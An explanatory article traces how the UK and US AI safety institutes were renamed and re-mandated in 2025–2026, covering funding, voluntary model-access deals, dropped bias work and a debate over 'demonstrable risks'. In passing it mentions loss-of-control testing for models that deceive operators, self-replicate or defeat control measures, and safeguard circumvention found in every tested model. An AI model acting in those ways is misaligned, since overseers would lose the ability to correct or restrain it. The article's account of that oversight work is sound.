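# The 2025 renaming and re-mandating of the US and UK AI safety institutes

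## What the two institutes were before 2025

In autumn 2023 the UK and US governments each announced an institute to test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers to the public. Both governments later changed their institute's name and mandate (the official statement of its purpose, what it should examine and whom it works for). The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept its initials (UK AISI). The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

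Both institutes work on frontier models. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. By this definition, a frontier model of 2023 no longer qualifies.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold up. UK AISI used several methods in its first year, which Ilott and Leung, its director and chief technology officer, described in *Our First Year* (November 2024). Researchers use automated benchmarks of hundreds of questions to assess a model quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model through realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble drug trials, researchers let novices or computer science students use the model and measure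 whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task. The results give a government evidence about a model but do not pass or fail it, and Ilott and Leung wrote that they were not "government safety certificates".

### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before 2023, only the companies that built frontier models could test them in depth, and those companies had a commercial reason to proceed whatever the tests found. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that became UK AISI, called for a neutral third party because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that companies shared no common testing standard and that only governments could run national security tests. Such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge, and private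 firms might face legal trouble for running them.

The argument for the American institute was much the same. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, made it in July 2024 at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She argued that federal agencies already had expertise on cyberattacks and biological risks, and that somebody had to turn the competing practices of laboratories and nonprofits into one standard.

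Neither argument would have mattered much without people who could do the work. When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the British taskforce, its parent department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher.

### The British body: three names in 2023

UK AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers put £100 million into it on 24 April 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* described its job mainly in economic terms. It was to build "sovereign" national capability, spread the use of the models across the economy and buy them for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The announcement also mentioned safety, largely as a condition of public trust and wide adoption.

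The emphasis shifted to safety over the summer. When the government appointed Hogarth on 18 June, it made safety research a key focus for the months before an international summit on AI safety that autumn (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and his government published the institute's mandate on 2 November, during the summit at Bletchley Park. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

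The chair of a Lords committee remarked on these "continual name changes" at a hearing, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Ministers had shifted the body's focus from AI adoption towards risk in about six months, and had needed only an announcement to do so. Their successors in 2025 could change its focus the same way.

In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), DSIT promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, according to Hogarth's progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). By May it had more than 30 and was about to open an office in San Francisco, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Its research directors included Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at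 Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models.

### The American body: an institute inside NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to support the duties the order gave to Commerce.

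The US institute's first tasks were typical of NIST's work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) lists developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could examine emerging risks. Kelly came to the institute from the White House, where she had helped to drive the executive order. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who co-invented the technique of training language models on human feedback, was head of safety. A consortium of 280 companies, universities and other groups advised the institute.

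Congress provided little money. The spending bill for fiscal year 2024 included $10 million, which the Senate Commerce Committee welcomed in *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British budget at around ten times the American one.

US AISI's role grew in October 2024, when Biden issued a national security memorandum directing it to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the memorandum also required the institute to send findings from its safety assessments to the president's national security adviser and other agencies.

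### What "safety" covered

The British founding paper is the fuller of the two mandates and the better baseline for later changes. It gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and named four areas for early evaluations:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** These are abilities that could help a malicious person, for example in cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, "large-scale disinformation campaigns, and weapons acquisition".
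- **Societal impacts.** Here DSIT listed psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions", and systemic discrimination.
- **System safety and security.** Testers would attack a model's safeguards to find their limits.
- **Loss of control.** This is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Testers would look for abilities such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously or adapting to attempts to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI.

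DSIT treated both AI safety and AI security as in scope, but defined security much more narrowly. AI safety meant "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, including social and economic harms. AI security meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks.

The list had begun to shrink well before the institute was renamed. In February 2024 Hogarth limited the misuse work to chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks, and described the societal work as a study of how people use AI and how it affects them. His description no longer included bias or democracy. The institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts. That omission may only reflect which tests were ready first, since Ilott and Leung still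 listed societal impacts among the institute's targets six months later.

The American founding announcement assigned tasks but contained no comparable list of dangers. Kelly named some in July 2024, when she spoke of draft guidance to developers on preventing deliberate misuse, by which she meant harmful synthetic content, more potent cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons.

### No act and no power to compel

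Neither institute's existence or duties were set out in legislation, which a minister or president cannot change alone. UK AISI inherited the taskforce's place in DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant answered for the spending, its ministers answered to Parliament, and Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's web page for the AI Security Institute.

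The legal origin of US AISI is more contested. NIST and the Commerce Department both credited the founding to President Biden's direction. Robusto, in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an analysis for an advocacy group that supported the institute, points out that the executive order did not create it. Commerce used its long-standing powers to set it up within NIST, so the institute survived when President Trump repealed the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Robusto expected its staff to carry on until the president told Commerce to change course, and no law prevented him from doing so.

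Supporters and opponents of the US institute both pointed out that it had no basis in legislation. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted Congress to strengthen the institute, complained that it rested on an administrative change within an agency, and Brookings called its establishment temporary in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) objected that it had "no authorization from Congress to receive funding or even exist". The magazine also maintained that Congress had never appropriated money for it, which seems inconsistent with the $10 million that the senators had welcomed. But an appropriation funds a body for a year without fixing its duties or protecting it from reorganisation.

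Neither institute was a regulator, and neither could block a release or order a company to hand over a model. Kelly said US AISI was "not a regulatory organization", and Donelan wrote much the same of the British institute. DSIT added that UK AISI would not designate any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

The United States came closest to compulsion outside its institute. Biden's order had told the commerce secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report their plans for training powerful models and the results of their safety tests. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule requiring this in September 2024, but the administration left office without making it final.

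When the British government said that it would legislate, UK AISI leaders Ilott and Leung called this a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for the job. Bills in Congress would have given US AISI a legal basis as well.

### Access by agreement

Neither institute had legal powers, so both depended on companies voluntarily agreeing to let them test models. The first such agreement dates from May 2023, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and obtained a promise of "early or priority access". According to TIME, his officials then had to work out what the phrase meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request because officials decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than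 pressing them. The companies did agree to keep no logs of the institute's testing, which settled the worry that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them.

At Bletchley that November, a wider group of ten countries, the European Union and companies including Meta, Microsoft and xAI backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Hogarth reported three months later that testing before release had begun. Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get the unreleased models it had been promised. By January 2025, UK AISI had tested at least three frontier models before launch, according to TIME: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, most of the 16 models tested in the first year may already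 have been public.

The United States reached its own agreements on 29 August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company, giving US AISI access to major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also do joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with UK AISI, with which it had signed a cooperation agreement that April. NIST's announcement mentioned no requirement for either company to act on the suggestions or to delay a release until they arrived. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

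DSIT nevertheless hoped that evaluations would "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks", and some later proposals would make an institute's finding the trigger for a halt to AI training. Both uses depend on the institute officially declaring, to its government or the public, that a serious risk is present or near. Such a declaration might embarrass ministers, alarm investors or upset the companies whose goodwill the tests depend on. The government also writes the institute's mandate, chooses its leaders and pays its staff. If it can redirect the institute whenever it likes, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the institute to declare a risk that the government does not want to hear about.

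## How the UK changed its institute's mandate in February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025 and revised the list of risks it was to study. He did not need a parliamentary vote to make these changes, which he announced in a speech abroad and reported to Parliament ten days later.

Four documents set out the new mandate: the speech, a press release from the same day, a written statement to Parliament and a letter to a committee chair. They are consistent on most subjects but differ on loss of control and on whether the institute was changing.

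### The Paris summit

Kyle spoke three days after the AI Action Summit in Paris ended. The summit was a successor to the 2023 Bletchley summit, and France, the host, had asked governments to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed it, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The declaration's priorities include wider access to AI, less concentrated markets and environmental sustainability. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention national security.

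The UK and the US declined to sign the international AI declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of it but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. At least the complaint about national security fits the declaration's text. Twycross (2025), a government minister in the Lords, gave the same two reasons in a letter that July.

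The American objection was broader. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", a line Axios (2025) quoted alongside its report that the institute would be renamed. When journalists asked whether Britain was following the United States, a Downing Street spokesman replied, "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the communique, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

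### The announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The government published the speech as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He also said its staff were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

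Kyle then said the institute's researchers were studying whether AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, how attackers might use it against computer systems, and how it could undermine human control. He cited the institute's findings that in 2024, models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

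Kyle's speech included new orders for the institute. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would assess scientific capabilities with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. He had also "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. He had mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier in the speech. The government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

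The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contains most of this and adds fraud to the list of crimes. The government wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and included Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change".

### What Kyle told Parliament

On 24 February Kyle made a written statement in the Commons, which the government repeated in the Lords under the title AI Security Institute. He now said the new name better described the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Its work, he wrote, "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. This wording describes existing practice, whereas the press release was about what the institute would not do in future.

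The same day, Kyle (2025) returned to the stronger wording in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, writing that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". In the letter he described the exclusion as a rule for the future, although he told Parliament that day that it had always applied.

In both documents, Kyle said that other work in his department would address bias. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported the development of solutions to bias and discrimination, and its work on AI assurance was meant to ensure that organisations adopted AI safely. This partly answered a question that Fortune magazine had asked the government ten days earlier about who would monitor bias. Kyle did not say that either programme would test frontier models for bias, which the institute's founding paper had proposed doing.

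### Old and new wording

The table compares Kyle's four documents with the 2023 mandate and the testing programme that the AI Safety Institute (2024) published in February 2024.

| Subject | Before (2023–24) | February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Among the subjects for evaluation in 2023 | Outside the institute's focus; other programmes responsible | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the subjects for evaluation | Outside the institute's focus | Excluded, though never assigned |
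| Disinformation and privacy | Among the subjects for evaluation in 2023 | No mention | Dropped from ministers' wording |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority | A priority, with the defence laboratory as partner | Kept |
| Cyber-attack | A priority | A priority, drawing on the National Cyber Security Centre | Kept |
| Safeguards | A priority | Kyle reported test results in Munich | Kept |
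| Loss of control | One of four areas for evaluation | Explicit in the speech, indirect in the statement and letter, absent from the press release | Kept, with weaker wording |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Only cybercrime named | A new team with the Home Office | Added |
| Models from any country | Open and closed models; no reference to origin | An instruction to test them "wherever they come from" | Added |

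The meaning of "security" also changed. In Kyle's documents it refers mainly to dangers that AI poses to the nation and its citizens, which the department had called "safety" in 2023, and no longer to the protection of AI systems. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" ordinarily concerns harm in general, while "security" usually implies an adversary. The new name therefore fits threats from criminals and hostile states better than it fits a model that escapes its operators' control without anyone intending it, or one that gives worse advice to poorer people.

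The institute's one-sentence mission changed less than the ministers' lists. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung described it as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The current version, on the AI Security Institute's web page, is to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new wording drops "safety" but would allow the institute to study bias again, since the restriction to security comes from the minister's announcements and not from the mission.

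### What became of loss of control

Some early reports suggested that the government had dropped loss of control as a subject. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". Fortune published the article at 00:01 London time on the day of the speech, so Meyer was probably working from the press release, which does not mention loss of control.

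The speech contradicts this reading. Kyle told his audience in Munich that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was thinking particularly of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. He also cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

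Kyle repeated the passage about the report from his conference speech in both the written statement to Parliament and the letter. In the statement, he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission". Both documents were milder than the speech, leaving out the sentence about catastrophe and the phrase "human control".

*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published under its new name, lists autonomous systems as one of six areas of risk. The institute planned to study whether models can defeat the measures meant to control them, and whether they are inclined to try. In December 2025 a minister confirmed this work in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that loss of control "warrants close attention" and that the institute's role was to build up evidence on such risks (Narayan, 2025). In October, according to the House of Lords Library, the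 head of MI5, the domestic security service, had named the institute among the organisations that should be thinking about AI systems that evade human control.

Loss of control therefore remained in the mandate, but Kyle announced no team or partner for it. He announced a new team and a partner ministry for work on crime, and a defence laboratory as a partner for weapons research.

### Whether the work changed

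Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although in the same press release the government called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised". His assurance was accurate for much of the programme, as the institute continued its existing tests for weapons, cyber-attack, safeguards and autonomy.

The assurance was wrong about crime. Cybercrime had been part of the remit since 2023, but work with the Home Office on fraud and child abuse images was new. It is harder to tell whether the defence partnership was new, because the press release presents it as still to come, while Kyle, in his letter ten days later, describes the collaboration in the present tense.

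Bias is the most disputed case, and the institute's own publications are evidence against the minister's position. In the February 2024 programme, the AI Safety Institute reported two studies of bias. Its researchers repeated an academic experiment on image generators and found that newer models still produced stereotyped pictures. They also designed a test in which a language model gave career advice to fictional teenagers. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually recommended becoming a historian.

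At the launch, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Meyer adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal harms, including biases that AI might reinforce in transport or emergency services. The team had therefore not "always focussed" only on the priorities of 2025.

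But there may have been little bias work left for Kyle to stop. The institute had prepared the two studies as demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, and warned that they were not robust evaluations. It said then that its next societal studies would focus on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. None of the six areas in the research agenda published after the renaming is bias, but the agenda still includes "societal resilience" and "human influence", which covers manipulation and deception. Meyer was therefore too sweeping in reporting that the institute no longer watched societal risks.

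"Won't change" was thus a fair description of most of the projects under way in February 2025, but not of the mandate, because the government had withdrawn a subject that the institute could previously have taken up again on its own initiative. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute acknowledged some political influence on its programme, writing that it had "evolved and sharpened" the programme in response to changes in AI, "as well as government and international priorities".

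Critics objected mainly to the institute dropping its focus on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the decision a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was less concerned about the name, saying that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on".

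### The agreement with Anthropic

The government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the agreement the day before. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI could improve access to government information and services. They also intended to look for opportunities in scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. Anthropic would provide data on how people use its models at work, to inform economic policy.

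The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and the parties said it would not affect later purchasing decisions. Anthropic has since announced that the technology department selected it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website for public services. The assistant's first use was to help people find work and training.

Under one clause of the agreement, Anthropic and the institute would continue to study the capabilities and "security risks" of AI systems together, in order "to enable the significant AI opportunities". The department that ran the institute was now seeking a partnership in public services with a company whose models the institute tested. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic could also have embarrassed the minister who had signed the memorandum. The memorandum gave Anthropic no say over the institute's results, but it also had no provision to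 keep the testing separate from the commercial relationship.

### Four explanations

The government said the change clarified what the institute already did. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said in the release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The history partly supports him. National security experts had advised the institute since its launch, and its work on misuse had narrowed a year before the renaming. Some observers saw an expansion. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a move beyond "more existential risks" to fraud and child abuse. But wanting to clarify the mandate does not explain why the minister acted that week, or why he told an international audience that his scientists were not looking into freedom of speech.

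Many commentators thought he was addressing Washington. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance's Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) reported that Britain was reshaping its policy to align with the United States, and Meyer used the word "lockstep". Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) took the same view nine months later, citing the refusal in Paris and then the institute's renaming, which the US followed by renaming its own in June. According to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), Politico had noticed wording changes on the institute's website that matched themes in Vance's speech.

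The passage on freedom of speech is the best evidence for this view. The subject had not been among the institute's evaluation priorities, so Kyle had no practical reason to rule it out. Vance, however, had said in Paris that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", and his administration could have seen a British body that tested models for bias or disinformation as a censor. Downing Street had denied American influence, but that denial concerned the declaration and came before the renaming. But Kyle also called loss of control catastrophic only three days after Vance mocked worry about safety. He seems to have adapted the institute's public description to American preferences much more than its technical programme.

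The third explanation is economic. The government promised in the title of its press release to "unleash growth", and Kyle said the changes would help to "grow the economy". He assured companies in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He reasoned that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, and that the institute's work would earn that trust. The institute's founding paper of 2023 had also argued that safer AI would lead to wider adoption. Growth explains the tone of the announcement and the deal with Anthropic, but not the exclusion of bias, which can also destroy trust, as Birtwistle's warning about public opinion implies.

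Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed that the government was shifting its attention to the use of frontier AI by the armed forces and security services (Khlaaf, 2025). She wrote that such use was itself dangerous because the models have security weaknesses and adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the systems before they were ready.

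The documents support only part of Khlaaf's criticism. Kyle announced his changes at a security conference and brought defence and intelligence bodies closer to the institute. But he asked the defence laboratory to help assess what models can do, and he did not direct the institute in any of his four documents to prepare or approve AI for military use. Khlaaf also demanded that evaluation be "insulated from industry partnerships". The evidence is stronger on this point, because Kyle had signed an agreement with Anthropic the day before his speech.

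## How the US changed its institute's mandate, twice

The American changes took longer than the British one. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025, but US AISI had no new mandate until June, when his commerce secretary also renamed it. Between those dates, NIST rewrote what it asked of the institute's outside partners. The institute got its second new name in autumn 2026, after Trump decided that the government should stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

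### The revoked order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order called Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) explained that the order cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110, the AI order of October 2023. This immediately halted the requirement that leading companies share safety test results with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025).

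Trump signed another order on 23 January, Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. In it he told his advisers to identify anything done under the Biden order that might "present obstacles to" his own policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). US AISI had survived the Biden order's revocation, but its work supporting that order now came under review.

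The Conference Board, a business research group, thought it unclear whether the institute would continue, even though it had a separate legal foundation. Bloomberg Law put the institute's staff at about 30 and called its future doubtful in *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). But Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing and said it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world," according to Fortune (2025).

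### New instructions for partner researchers

The first substantive change came in the cooperative research agreement that companies, universities and other members of the institute's consortium sign with NIST. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version. Smith (2025) summarised the differences in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs.

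Other evidence supports parts of this account. In its 2023 call for members, NIST listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise it wanted. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) reported in April that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. The phrase "ideological bias" echoes Trump's order of 23 January, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

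Kyle had told the British institute not to work on bias. The American government still used the word, but to mean political slant rather than unfair treatment of groups of people. Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that unfair treatment is a measurable fault, not an ideology. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. ChatGPT's replies to varieties other than standard American and British English scored 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension.

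A researcher could still argue that such a study satisfies the new instruction because it reduces bias of every kind, but that argument is harder to make to an agency that has just deleted "AI fairness" from its list of useful skills.

The subject did not disappear completely. In May 2026 NIST renamed the partner group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, listed "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" among the consortium's task groups. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security. However, existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and NIST wanted the consortium to work on investment and "economically beneficial adoption" as well as measurement and security.

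### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". US AISI never had the power to limit anyone, and the complaint better fits the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which Trump had cancelled in January.

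Lutnick made the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. He then gave it six functions:

1. **Guidelines and voluntary standards.** This continues the earlier work but narrows it. In 2023 the Commerce Department had asked for standards on safety, security and testing, and for ways to authenticate AI-generated content. Lutnick asked only for guidelines to measure and improve security, and for help to industry in developing voluntary standards.

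2. **Agreements and evaluations.** CAISI would go on making voluntary agreements with developers, and would lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick narrowed the choice of tests by telling it to focus on "demonstrable risks". The center later renegotiated its existing agreements to fit the secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

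3. **Comparisons with rivals.** This function is new. CAISI would assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". The 2023 tasks included nothing of the kind.

4. **Flaws in adversaries' systems.** This is also new as a separate task. CAISI would look for security holes, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or subvert a system. Lutnick added "other covert, malicious behavior". Researchers who study loss of control look for covert behaviour too, but in models from any country. Lutnick asked for the search only in adversaries' models.

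5. **Coordination with other agencies.** This continues what Biden's national security memorandum had begun in October 2024. Lutnick named the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. He did not repeat the memorandum's requirement that the institute send its safety findings to the president's national security adviser, nor did he cancel it.

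6. **Representation abroad.** CAISI would defend American companies against foreign regulation and work for "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This reverses the institute's earlier approach to other governments, which had centred on joint work such as its 2024 agreement with UK AISI.

The list of dangers shrank less than the change of name suggests. Unlike the British government, the Commerce Department had never published a detailed list, so Lutnick had less to remove. He kept cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons from the examples Elizabeth Kelly gave in July 2024, but dropped harmful synthetic content. He did not mention loss of control, but neither did the founding announcement. The center's purpose, and whom it was supposed to help, changed more.

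### Could a forecast count as a "demonstrable risk"?

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". He gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and the word could mean at least three things.

Given his examples, it is unlikely to mean only harm that has already happened. In June 2025, nobody was known to have carried out a biological or chemical attack with the help of a frontier model. If only past harm counted, CAISI would have had no reason to test for two of the three dangers he named.

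A more natural meaning is that testers can demonstrate the dangerous ability. A human uplift study does this when it measures how much a model improves novices' performance on a step towards a weapon, even though the attack remains hypothetical. Lutnick's previous sentence supports this meaning, because he asked for evaluations of capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", and "may" allows for harm that has not yet occurred.

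Some evidence about loss of control would then qualify. Tests for deception or self-replication demonstrate an ability, as an uplift study does, and CAISI could report the results if it could connect them to national security. A forecast that a model two generations away will escape its developers would not qualify, because it depends on extrapolating from today's models and on guesses about future safeguards, and no test of an existing system can settle either.

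A sceptical official could set a higher standard and ask for proof of every step from a model's abilities to actual harm. Much of that path is familiar for biological weapons, since states have built them and terrorists have sought them, so a model that helps such people worsens a known danger. Because a catastrophic loss of control over AI has no precedent, the official could accept every test result and still deny that anyone had demonstrated the risk.

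It is reasonable to want demonstrations, because CAISI had few staff and a measured result is more likely than a prediction to persuade a doubtful minister or company. But if a loss of control could not be undone, full proof would come too late to help. The British government had wanted evaluations to serve as an "early warning system", which requires acting on partial evidence.

The wording allows CAISI's staff to work on loss of control, because "such as" makes the three examples illustrative and "focus on" sets a priority without forbidding other work. But it doesn't protect staff who do this work, because the text supports both a director who argues that the mandate allows testing for loss of control and a commerce secretary who objects that the risk is not demonstrable.

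### The duty to oppose foreign regulation

Lutnick told CAISI to represent the United States abroad and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Trade officials do this routinely, but it is an unusual job for a body that measures how dangerous the same technologies are.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, and most of these developers are American. If CAISI found that a leading American model could evade its operators' control, European officials would have a strong argument for strict rules, based on evidence from the US government's own scientists. CAISI would then have to argue against regulation that its own evidence supported, or explain why the regulation was necessary.

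The words "burdensome and unnecessary" leave some room for that explanation. Read literally, they do not require CAISI to resist a rule that is needed, and an agency with good test data is well placed to say which rules are needed. Someone could also defend the duty on technical grounds, since regulators who do not understand evaluations may demand useless ones, and NIST's scientists could talk them out of it. But Lutnick gave no test for deciding whether a regulation is necessary, and he left the decision inside a department whose job is to promote American business.

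In Munich, Kyle made a milder version of the same promise, telling companies that testing was not a barrier to market access. He did not ask UK AISI to argue with other countries about their laws.

### The Action Plan

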